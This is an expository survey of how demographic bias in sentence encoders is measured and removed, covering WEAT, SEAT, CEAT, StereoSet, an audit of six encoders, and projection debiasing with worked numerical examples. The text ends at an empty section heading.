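# Measuring and removing demographic bias in sentence encoders, and its limits in retrieval

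## What sentence encoders do and the three things called bias

A sentence encoder is a model that maps a sentence or document to one fixed-length vector, called an embedding, which is usually a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. A computer can measure how close two embeddings are, even if the texts differ greatly in length. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups the uses of embeddings by purpose: judging whether two texts mean the same thing, finding documents relevant to a query, and supplying input features to another model, such as a classifier. Search engines depend on embeddings, as do many hiring tools and chatbots that look up documents before answering.

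Embeddings also carry information about people. A biography that contains "she" has a different embedding from the same biography with "he", and the difference can change what a search engine ranks first or what a classifier predicts. Since 2016 researchers have proposed many ways to measure and reduce this effect. But they have used "bias" to mean at least three different things, and a method that removes one may leave another in place.

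### From text to vector

Most encoders use the transformer, a neural network that repeatedly updates the vector for each word in light of the other words. An influential example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a classification token, called CLS, in front. Each token starts as the sum of vectors for the token itself, its position, and which of two possible text segments it belongs to. The tokens then pass through 12 layers, or 24 in the larger version. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors to its left and right. By the last layer, the vector for "nurse" depends on the whole sentence, so it differs after "she" and after "he".

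This leaves one vector per token, and pooling combines them into one vector for the text. Zhang and colleagues write it as a weighted sum, x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where xᵢ is the final vector of token i. CLS pooling gives the CLS token a weight of 1 and all other tokens a weight of 0. Mean pooling gives every token a weight of 1/n. Encoders built from text-generating language models often use the last token instead, because each token in such models has access only to earlier tokens, so only the last can draw on the whole text. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) removes that restriction so that attention runs in both directions, then uses mean pooling.

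The choice of pooling affects how a single pronoun reaches the embedding. Mean pooling averages the vector for "she" directly into the embedding, while CLS pooling relies on attention to carry the pronoun's contribution to the CLS token first. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) traced the gender signal through search models of both types and found this difference.

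A system usually compares two embeddings by their dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) or their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The two measures are equal for vectors of length 1.

### General encoders, bi-encoders and cross-encoders

BERT's developers originally trained it to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens and to predict whether one sentence followed another. Neither task requires sentences with similar meanings to have similar pooled vectors. Devlin and colleagues warn that the CLS vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model is trained further, a step called fine-tuning.

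In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared the cosine similarities of sentence vectors with human ratings of how alike the sentences are. A score of 100 means that the two rank sentence pairs identically. BERT's CLS vector averaged 29 and its mean-pooled vector 55. Averaging older, context-free word vectors did better, at 61. After fine-tuning on labelled sentence pairs, the same BERT model reached 75. Distances between raw BERT vectors are thus a rather poor guide to meaning, which is a reason for caution about any bias measure that relies on them.

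Encoders intended for similarity now mostly go through contrastive training. Each training example consists of a text x, a partner y⁺ that belongs with it, and several texts yᵢ⁻ that do not. With s for similarity and τ for a constant that sets how sharply the model separates them, the standard loss is

L = −log [ exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(x, yᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ].

Training lowers L by moving x closer to its partner and further from the rest. Any feature that helps identify the right partner helps with this, and the gender of the person described can be one. If most of the nursing texts in the data are about women, nothing in the formula penalizes the encoder for using that pattern.

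In search, an encoder of this sort works as a bi-encoder, or dense retriever, which encodes the query and document separately and scores them by the similarity of their vectors. This makes search fast because the documents can be encoded in advance. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) encoded 21 million Wikipedia passages and stored the results in a vector index, a data structure for finding nearby vectors quickly. When a question arrives, only the question needs to be encoded.

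A cross-encoder is a ranking model that reads a query and a document together and outputs a relevance score. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) joined the query and a passage into a single input and passed the CLS vector through a one-layer network to get the probability that the passage was relevant. Attention can then match the two texts word by word, but the model must run once for every pair. Reimers and Gurevych calculate that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes BERT about 50 million runs, or 65 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about five seconds using separate embeddings. Search systems therefore often collect candidates with a faster method and reorder them with a cross-encoder. Nogueira and Cho, for example, reordered the top thousand results of a keyword search. The model family in *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) includes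 both embedding models and a cross-encoder for this purpose.

A vector index attaches to the output of a bi-encoder. A classifier head, a small layer that turns a vector into probabilities for a set of labels, attaches to the pooled vector of any encoder. Engineers may train the head alone or together with the encoder.

BERT is old by the standards of the field, but its descendants are still widely used. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compares 24 embedding models, most of which are BERT-like encoders with contrastive training. One family starts from text-generating language models instead.

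### From word vectors to sentence encoders

Research on bias in embeddings began with single words. Word2vec and similar systems assign each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that such vectors reproduce gender stereotypes as analogies, and proposed a way to remove these stereotypes. A year later Caliskan and colleagues published the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They used it to find the same biases in word vectors that psychologists had measured in people, according to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018).

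Sentence encoders soon displaced word vectors, and the methods for debiasing word vectors did not carry over easily. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons. Researchers can list the words that ought to be neutral because a vocabulary is finite, but they can't list all sentences. Retraining the model each time someone found a new bias would also take too long, since training a model like BERT took hundreds of machines several weeks, whereas one machine could retrain a set of word vectors within hours. May and colleagues had extended WEAT to sentences in 2019. Liang and colleagues extended bias removal to sentences by correcting the embeddings after training.

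### Association, leakage and unequal outcome

A protected attribute is a demographic trait, such as gender or race, that should not affect a given decision. Whether a trait is protected depends on the decision. Chen and colleagues point out that a search for "ovarian cancer" should favour documents about women, whereas a search for "how to become CEO" should treat documents the same whether they are worded for men, for women or neutrally.

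Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, criticise research in this area for often failing to state who is harmed and why the behaviour is harmful. They distinguish representational harms, such as stereotyping, from allocational harms, in which one group receives fewer resources or opportunities. Both categories describe effects on people, so when evaluating an encoder it helps to be more specific about what is being measured.

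Association is the kind of bias in which texts about one group lie closer to stereotyped texts than texts about another group do. An association test measures this, for example by checking whether sentences about women lie closer to sentences about housework than sentences about men do. The test requires only the encoder and some well-chosen texts, without labelled data or an application.

Leakage is the degree to which a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a protected attribute such as gender or race, can recover that attribute from embeddings. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, describe the probe as an attacker who sees only the vector and tries to reconstruct the attribute. Leakage doesn't require stereotyping, since an embedding may reveal that a text is about a woman without associating her with the kitchen. Leakage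 can be nearly total in current models. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted applicants' self-reported gender from a commercial OpenAI model's embeddings of their résumés, essays, letters and transcripts, scoring 99.6% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

Unequal outcome means that a system built on the encoder treats people or documents differently. Gallegos and colleagues give a general condition for groups G and G′: |M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε, where M is a statistic computed for each group and ε is a small tolerance. In a classifier, M could be the share of actual surgeons whom the system labels as surgeons. In a search engine, it could be the average position of documents about each group. One can also change only the gendered words in a document and check whether its score changes. All of these results depend on the query,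 the classifier head and the pool of candidates as well as the encoder.

### One biography, two encoders

Replacing "She" with "He" in the invented biography "She has been a nurse at the county hospital for ten years" gives a counterfactual pair, two texts that differ only in their demographic words. Suppose that embeddings have three coordinates, and that encoders A and B both embed her biography as (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) and his as (0.8, 0.5, −0.3). The encoders differ slightly in the vectors they give to a stereotyped sentence about caring for others, used in the association test, and to a recruiter's query for an experienced nurse.

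| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Caring sentence | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0.2) |
| Its dot product with her / his biography | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.82 |
| Recruiter's query | (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.3, 0) |
| Its dot product with her / his biography | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Association test | passes | fails |
| Leakage test | fails | fails |
| Equal ranking for this query | fails | passes |

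Encoder A shows no stereotyped association on the sentence tested, yet it ranks the woman above the man for the same ten years of work. If a few dozen other candidates score between 0.84 and 0.90, he drops off the first page. Encoder B shows the stereotyped association but ranks the two equally. An auditor who ran only the association test would therefore approve Encoder A, even though it puts the man at a disadvantage. A probe can recover gender perfectly from either encoder using only the sign of the third coordinate.

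Association implies some leakage, at least on the same texts. If women's biographies lie closer on average to the caring sentence than men's do, a probe can use that closeness to help predict gender. But leakage can occur without association, as in encoder A.

The absence of leakage also does not guarantee equal outcomes. Suppose 80 of 100 women are nurses, and 20 of 100 men are. A classifier whose embeddings contain no gender information will tend to label the same number of people in each group as nurses. If that number is 50, it must miss at least 30 of the female nurses but could find every male nurse. Whether this is fair depends on whether fairness means equal selection rates or equal error rates.

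It also matters whether bias concerns the people a text describes or the people who wrote it. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. A population consists of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners, and each group uses the name of one other group as a negative word. Southerners use "northern" this way, so a sentiment classifier learns to associate the word with negativity. If an engineer removes the association to be fair to northerners, the model serves them no better, because they never use the word, and it gets worse at understanding southerners. Removing an association would help a group only if its members used the word more than other people did, or differently. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption, and find little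 support for it in the social sciences.

### Where one can intervene

A developer who wants to reduce bias can act on the text, the training, the finished vector or the ranked list. Acting on the text means changing the encoder's input, for example by scrubbing, which deletes or neutralises explicit demographic words. Acting on the training means changing the encoder's objective or its training examples. Acting on the finished vector means transforming every embedding the encoder produces, without changing the encoder. Acting on the ranked list means reordering the results without changing their scores.

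The literature usually calls these stages pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, but authors use the terms inconsistently. Projection, for example, subtracts from an embedding its component along a chosen direction or subspace. Gallegos and colleagues classify it as pre-processing, while Shen and colleagues classify it as post-processing. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposed format for documenting such methods, uses post-processing to mean changing a model's results. Naming the point at which a method acts avoids the confusion.

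The points also differ in how much work they require. After retraining a bi-encoder, a search company has to encode its whole collection again, because the old vectors no longer match the new queries. It can instead correct the finished vectors directly in the stored index, as long as it treats incoming queries in a compatible way. This doesn't work for a cross-encoder, which has no stored document vectors. Reordering a ranked list works with any model, but someone has to know or guess which group each document concerns, and the embeddings still leak as much demographic information as before.

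## Measuring bias by the similarity between sentences

Most association tests for sentence encoders derive from WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test. Researchers have also borrowed benchmarks originally written for models that predict missing words. All these tests rest on assumptions about what it means for two vectors to be close, and several of these assumptions have failed when researchers checked them.

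### The association score

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to study attitudes people may not report. The test times people as they sort words into paired categories. Most people are quicker when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) replaced the reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors.

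WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. The association score of a target word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / [standard deviation of s over X and Y together].

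A positive d means that X leans towards A more than Y does. The value cannot exceed 2, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. Here is a small example with invented similarities:

| Name | office | salary | home | wedding | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Joan | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

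The men's names average 0.15 and the women's −0.15. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.183, so d = 0.30/0.183 = 1.64, a very large effect.

A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. It reassigns the names to X and Y in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Four names allow six assignments, and only the real one reaches 0.30, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17, which is far from significant. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also notes that a large effect size does not guarantee significance. With eight names in each set, as in the original career test, there are 12,870 assignments and p can fall much lower.

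The effect size also doesn't depend on the scale of the similarities in the table. If they were all ten times closer together, the gap and the standard deviation would both shrink tenfold, and d would still be 1.64. A large d means that the two sets separate cleanly, even if the differences between them are tiny.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were (d = 1.50), European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41), and men's names were closer to career words than women's names were (1.81). A related score, for how close 50 occupations were to female words, correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in them. So closeness to female words can reflect a fact about the labour market as well as a stereotype. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reserve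 the word "prejudice" for associations with harmful consequences, and say that no algorithm can identify these by itself.

### Templates and sampled sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extends WEAT to sentences by putting each word into simple templates, such as "This is Katie." and "Katie is here." The templates are meant to add as little meaning as possible. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) then applies the WEAT formulas to the embeddings of these sentences.

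They tested seven encoders. On the career and family test, averaged GloVe vectors and two older sentence encoders had effect sizes between 1.63 and 1.74. BERT and ELMo, which give a word different vectors in different sentences, scored 0.08 and −0.38. At face value, these newer models were less biased.

For ELMo this was a programming error. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran the tests and found that the original code had retrieved vectors for characters instead of tokens. With the error fixed, ELMo's score rose from −0.38 to 1.38. They also got a score of 1.05 for BERT, while the published scores had been negative or close to zero. The difference is probably because they had cleaned up the templates and used a different version of the model.

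The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) does without templates. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, collected sentences containing the WEAT words from 500 million Reddit comments. For each word they drew one of these sentences at random and took the word's vector in that sentence. They computed an effect size from the vectors, then repeated the draw 10,000 times. The combined effect size is a weighted average,

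CES = Σᵢ vᵢESᵢ / Σᵢ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1/(Vᵢ + σ²).

Here ESᵢ is the effect size in draw i, Vᵢ is its sampling variance, and σ² is the variance between draws. More precise draws get more weight, but if context strongly affects the effect size, σ² is much larger than the Vᵢ and the weights become nearly equal.

The same words gave very different effect sizes in different sentences, and sometimes the direction reversed. On a test of stereotypes about Mexican American women, the combined effect size was 1.51 for ELMo and −0.32 for GPT-2, a text-generating model. However, CEAT uses the vector of one word in its sentence, whereas a search engine uses the pooled vector of the whole text. Husse and Spitz found that effects were smaller and less often significant when they used whole-sentence vectors. They suspect that other content in the sentence obscures the association.

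### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

*Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) separates tests based on the similarity between sentences from tests based on the probabilities that a model assigns to words. The best-known datasets for word-probability tests are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, both from 2020, which contain sentences that crowdworkers wrote.

A StereoSet item is a sentence with a blank and three candidate words. One word fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one makes no sense. For example, the candidates for "The girl was very ___" might be "gentle", "ambitious" and "triangular". A masked language model such as BERT, which predicts hidden words, assigns each candidate a probability. The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of items in which the stereotyped word gets a higher probability than the contrary one, and its ideal value is 50. The language modelling score,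 lms, is the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful word gets a higher probability than the senseless one. The combined score, ICAT = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss)/50, has an ideal value of 100. A model with lms = 90 and ss = 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72.

CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences that differ only in the words for the group, with one sentence more stereotyped than the other. To score a sentence S, the procedure hides each shared word uᵢ in turn and adds up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden words: score(S) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | the rest of S). It leaves the group words visible so that a rare name does not lower a sentence's score just by being rare. The bias measure is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, and the ideal is 50.

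An embedding model outputs a vector and no word probabilities, so neither procedure works on it directly. A fairly natural substitute for StereoSet is to encode the context sentence and each completed sentence, then subtract the contrary completions' average similarity to the context from that of the stereotyped completions. This measures which completion is closer in meaning to the context rather than which word is more likely. CrowS-Pairs is harder to adapt because it has no separate context. The similarity between the two sentences of a pair is the same in both directions, so it can't show which one the encoder favours. An auditor would have to compare both sentences with a third text, and the result would depend on the text chosen.

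The two benchmarks often disagree, even on the models they were made for. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, scored several models before and after debiasing. When they trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on text with the gendered words swapped, its CrowS-Pairs score improved from 54.96 to 51.15 but its ICAT score worsened from 66.50 to 63.59. For a large version of BERT with similar training, CrowS-Pairs worsened and ICAT improved. They also found that debiasing sometimes reduced bias in a model's word probabilities while increasing the gender information in its internal vectors. A good score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the same model's embeddings.

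### From closer vectors to a biased encoder

The argument from an association score to a verdict on the encoder has several steps:

1. The words on each list represent the intended group or idea, and little else.
2. The sentences around those words do not affect the comparison.
3. A higher cosine similarity means that the encoder represents two texts as closer in meaning.
4. The difference between the groups is larger than chance would produce.
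5. So the encoder associates the group with the idea, including in texts outside the test.

An auditor who concludes from a low score that an encoder is unbiased is assuming that the test would have found a bias if there were one.

Word lists are a weak point of these tests. Tests of racial bias mostly use first names, since there are few single-word terms for racial groups. But names also suggest age and religion, and Husse and Spitz consider many of the listed names old-fashioned. They recommend words such as "woman" for gender, and names for race only because they see no better option. In a test of stereotypes about African American women, Guo and Caliskan had shortened "fried-chicken" to "chicken". When Husse and Spitz restored the full term, GPT-2's score went from −0.19 to 0.48, and they attribute the change of sign to this single entry.

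May and colleagues checked whether related lists give similar results, as one would expect. One test compares how strongly men and women are associated with mathematics and the arts, and another replaces mathematics with science. The p-values for the two tests were 0.00001 and 0.14 for BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 for GPT. They concluded that the encoders did not represent each list as a single coherent concept, and that the biases they had found might not extend to other words.

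The wording of the templates also affects the result. May and colleagues tested whether BERT places men's names closer than women's to words for competence. With the bare words, the effect size was −0.81, which favours women. It rose to 0.39 in neutral templates and to 1.17 in sentences such as "Amy is an engineer" and "The engineer is competent". None of these is significant after correction for the number of tests, so some of the variation may be noise, but an auditor could have reported any of the three results.

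Using natural sentences instead of templates doesn't settle how much bias a model has. Husse and Spitz found that templates gave larger effects on average in the more contextual models, whereas Reddit comments gave a larger number of significant effects. *Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (2022) points out that templates are easy to produce but cover few sentence patterns. It would be sensible to test on texts like those the system will encode, which for a hiring tool are neither templates nor Reddit comments.

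### Cosine similarity when vectors crowd together

May and colleagues suspected that cosine similarity was unsuitable for newer encoders. This was a reasonable suspicion about BERT, whose raw vectors are a poor guide to meaning. It is less reasonable for encoders trained contrastively, because that training optimises cosine similarity.

The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Adding a third coordinate of 3 to each gives (1, 0, 3) and (−1, 0, 3), which have a cosine of 0.8. The cosine is now high because the vectors share a large component that carries no information about their difference. The embeddings of many encoders also share a large component and so lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Mean-centring subtracts the average vector from every embedding, which removes the shared component and, in this example, restores the cosine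 to −1.

WEAT's effect size does not change if crowding shifts and shrinks all the similarities evenly. A recent audit shows that a raw average of similarities can change in this case.

### An audit of six encoders

Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, tested six multilingual encoders for possible use in hiring: LaBSE, a base version of E5, and four fine-tuned versions of E5. Two of the four were trained to classify pairs of texts as relevant or irrelevant (binary fine-tuning), and the other two were trained to reproduce a teacher model's outputs (knowledge distillation).

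One measure used Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of real biographies labelled with gender and occupation. For each of 28 occupations, Yadav averaged the cosine similarity between every man's biography and every woman's, and took a lower average to mean more bias. An initial analysis treated each pair as an independent observation. The largest occupation had up to 290 million pairs, and the test gave a p-value near 0 for a difference of just 0.0046 between models. But each biography appears in thousands of pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the analysis greatly overstated the amount of data.

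The corrected analysis uses one score per occupation and compares two models across the 28 occupations with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size. The table also gives Yadav's StereoSet scores for items about professions. A positive score means that stereotyped completions were closer to the context.

| Model | Similarity of men's and women's biographies | Change from E5-Base | p | StereoSet, professions |
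|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.383 | – | – | 0.0037 |
| E5-Base | 0.776 | – | – | 0.0018 |
| E5-Base, binary | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.218 | −0.0002 |
| E5-Base, distilled | 0.599 | −0.177 | 0.000000007 | 0.0129 |
| E5-Large, binary | 0.719 | −0.057 | 0.00006 | −0.0015 |
| E5-Large, distilled | 0.585 | −0.191 | 0.000000007 | 0.0066 |

The p-value for the distilled models is the lowest possible with 28 occupations, which means the similarity fell for every occupation. Yadav concludes that distillation increases measured bias. The E5-Large rows are less informative because there was no untuned E5-Large to compare them with.

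However, when Yadav mean-centred the embeddings, or removed the directions in which they varied most, the difference between the distilled and base models on Bias-in-Bios became unstable and in some cases reversed. A likely reason is that the measure does not compare the similarity between a man's and a woman's biography with a baseline, such as the similarity between two women's biographies. An encoder that spread all biographies further apart would therefore score as more biased, even if the spread had nothing to do with gender.

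That leaves StereoSet as the main support. Both distilled models have profession scores significantly above zero and E5-Base does not, which fits Yadav's conclusion. Spreading the vectors out would not alone explain this, since it would enlarge the noise as well. But Yadav did not test the difference between the models directly, and did not correct for making 24 comparisons. The pattern was reversed on items about race, where E5-Base had a significant stereotyped score of 0.0094 and its distilled version scored −0.0004. The audit gives good reason to retest an encoder after distillation, but it doesn't establish that distillation makes encoders more biased.

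### Adding a sentence about gender

Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, asked whether stating in the text that a person's gender is unknown would reduce an encoder's bias. The study covered 19 models, including several text-generating ones, and 48 occupations, 18 stereotypically female and 30 stereotypically male. For each occupation, Uriot encoded a short text about a person in that job and checked whether it was closer on average to 20 female words or 20 male words. The bias measure is the share of occupations whose text is closer to the words for the stereotyped gender.

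For the eight models ranked highest on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a public leaderboard, the share was between 0.94 and 0.98. Across the ranked models, better rank correlated with more bias, at 0.77. The correlation was 0.79 with a different measure of bias, which compares each occupation's position along a gender direction in the embedding space with ratings from ten volunteers. Uriot attributes this to stronger models capturing more of the relationships in text, including the one between gender and occupation.

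Adding the sentence helped only partly. The share of occupations on the stereotyped side fell to between 0.69 and 0.94 for the top eight models, and how much the sentence helped depended on the measure. For UAE-Large-V1, the correlation with the volunteers' ratings dropped from 0.61 to 0.02, but the share fell only from 0.96 to 0.85. In a similar test of ethnic groups and wealth, adding a sentence saying that the person's social status is unknown made matters worse. Five of the top eight models then placed every ethnic group closer to words for poverty, which Uriot calls over-compensation.

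It also appeared in a small search experiment with UAE-Large-V1, which used female, male and neutral versions of sentences about military commanders. A query that did not mention gender returned three female and three male versions in its top ten. Adding to the query that the person's gender was not known moved it closest to the female versions.

### What a null result means

Without any added sentence, four of Uriot's models had a share of only 0.38. This is 18 out of 48, the result if a model places all 48 occupations closer to the female words, because the 18 female jobs then count as stereotyped and the 30 male jobs do not. These models probably failed to separate the two genders at all, and Uriot cautions that low scores among the text-generating models do not show that their embeddings are unbiased. This also weakens the link between rank and bias, which may partly reflect a link between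 rank and the ability to represent gender.

May and colleagues write that SEAT "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence." ELMo's faulty score is one example. Small samples are another common cause of null results. None of Yadav's six encoders showed a significant bias on religion, but StereoSet has only 79 candidate sentences on that topic, and Yadav describes the result as underpowered rather than as a sign of fairness.

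Different tests may also detect different biases in the same encoder. Husse and Spitz ran eight bias tests on BERT, using the vector of the whole sentence in one version and the vector of the key word in the other. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.44, compared with 0.84 for ELMo. An association score alone doesn't show how a classifier or search engine built on the encoder will treat people, so that has to be tested separately.

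Null results arguably deserve some weight. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes an algorithm that generates association tests automatically instead of relying on lists from psychology, and argues that finding nothing in such a search is evidence for a lack of bias. That seems right to a point, because a broad search has more chances to find a problem than ten fixed tests do. According to Uriot, the search found remaining biases in word vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had already debiased.

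## Removing a bias direction by projection

The word vectors that still showed bias in that search had already gone through hard debiasing. This method finds a direction that represents gender and subtracts each vector's component along it. Sent-Debias, by Liang and colleagues, applies the same kind of projection to sentence embeddings. Both methods make assumptions about how vectors store gender, and the evidence for these assumptions is mixed.

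### Hard debiasing

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". A single pair would be unreliable because words have other uses; "man", for example, can also be an exclamation or a verb. The team subtracted each pair's average vector from the vectors of both words, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, and they took it as the gender direction, g.

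The next step, neutralising, replaces the vector w of each word that should be neutral with w − (w · g)g and rescales the result to length 1. To decide which words should be neutral, Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to list 218 gender-specific words, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words in the vocabulary. They treated the rest as neutral.

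Equalising deals with gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Let μ be the average of the pair, and let w_g and μ_g be the parts of w and μ that lie along g. Each word in the pair becomes

w′ = (μ − μ_g) + √(1 − ‖μ − μ_g‖²) · (w_g − μ_g)/‖w_g − μ_g‖.

"Grandmother" and "grandfather" now differ only along the gender direction, where they sit at equal distances on either side of zero. "Babysit" no longer has a gender component, so it is equally close to both. The drawback is that the pair also loses its other differences, such as the verb sense of "grandfather" in "grandfather a regulation", which "grandmother" lacks.

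Before debiasing, crowdworkers judged 19% of the 150 strongest she–he analogies to be stereotyped, compared with 6% afterwards. Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by at most 0.4 points.

### From words to sentences

Sent-Debias has four steps:

1. Choose attribute words. For gender, Liang and colleagues used the same ten pairs.
2. Find natural sentences that contain one of these words, and make a counterpart of each by swapping in the other word of the pair. The sentences came from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television series *Friends* and spoken video reviews.
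3. Encode all the sentences and apply PCA to the differences within pairs. The first k principal components, v₁ to vₖ, span the bias subspace.
4. Subtract from every new embedding h its projection onto that subspace:

ĥ = h − Σⱼ (h · vⱼ)vⱼ, with j running from 1 to k.

The method leaves out equalising because nobody can list all sentences in advance. In their task experiments, Liang and colleagues applied the projection to both neutral and gendered sentences, though they acknowledge that a sentence such as "she gave birth to me" should keep its gender.

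Here is an example with invented embeddings of two sentence pairs:

| Sentence | Embedding | Minus the pair's average | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| She fixed the engine | (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.08, −0.06, 0.9) |
| He fixed the engine | (−0.1, −0.3, 0.7) | (−0.3, −0.4, −0.1) | (0.08, −0.06, 0.7) |
| She sang a ballad | (0.5, 0.5, −0.9) | (0.3, 0.4, −0.1) | (0.08, −0.06, −0.9) |
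| He sang a ballad | (−0.1, −0.3, −0.7) | (−0.3, −0.4, 0.1) | (0.08, −0.06, −0.7) |

The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) accounts for 96% of the variation in the third column, so PCA returns it as v₁. Suppose that a new sentence, "The nurse was late", has the embedding (0.5, 0.25, 0.4). Its component along v₁ is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5, so

ĥ = (0.5, 0.25, 0.4) − 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.2, −0.15, 0.4).

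Before projection, the nurse sentence had a dot product of 0.735 with "She fixed the engine" and 0.155 with "He fixed the engine". After projection, the values are 0.385 and 0.305. A small gap remains because the gender differences in the two pairs were not quite parallel. Gender can still be recovered from the last column, where the third coordinate has an absolute value of 0.9 for women and 0.7 for men.

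The result of PCA depends on which average is subtracted first. Liang and colleagues' printed formula subtracts the average of all sentences about the same gender, rather than the average of each pair. In the example, this would leave (0, 0, ±0.9) for women and (0, 0, ±0.7) for men. PCA would then return the third coordinate, which separates engines from ballads, and the projection would remove the topic instead of the gender. The formula is probably a slip in notation, since they present the method as an extension of hard debiasing. The 2016 paper has a similar problem. At one point it describes PCA on the differences between paired words, but standard PCA software first subtracts the average of its inputs, which here is roughly the gender direction itself. According to a comment in the code of Responsibly, a Python library for measuring and reducing bias, the original program centres each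 pair on its midpoint.

### Tests on BERT and ELMo

Liang and colleagues ran six gender association tests on each of five encoders before and after projection. Three of the encoders were versions of BERT that they had first fine-tuned, one to classify the sentiment of film reviews, one to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and one to decide whether a passage answers a question. Each effect size in the table is the average absolute value of an encoder's six scores.

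| Encoder | Average effect size | Tests that moved towards zero | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.354 → 0.256 | 5 of 6 | – |
| BERT, sentiment | 0.290 → 0.212 | 3 of 6 | 92.7 → 89.1 |
| BERT, grammar | 0.180 → 0.218 | 2 of 6 | 57.6 → 55.4 |
| BERT, questions | 0.365 → 0.322 | 4 of 6 | 91.3 → 90.6 |
| ELMo | 0.345 → 0.333 | 4 of 6 | 89.6 → 90.0 (sentiment), 39.1 → 37.1 (grammar) |

Plain BERT improved the most, but across all five encoders, 12 of the 30 scores moved away from zero, and the average for the grammar model got worse. The question model's score on one test of science and the arts went from −0.09 to 0.72. The ELMo results are probably unreliable because the career score before debiasing is −0.38, the same value that Husse and Spitz later traced to a programming error.

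Liang and colleagues found that estimating the subspace from natural sentences instead of simple templates such as "I am a ___" modestly lowered BERT's average effect size, from 0.298 to 0.256. They also varied the number of Wikipedia sentences from 2,750 to 13,750 and, in a separate experiment, drew a fixed total of 1,080 sentences from one to four sources. Using more sentences or more sources tended to lower the average effect size and make it more stable, although the benefit of extra sentences soon levelled off for the question model.

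### More than two groups

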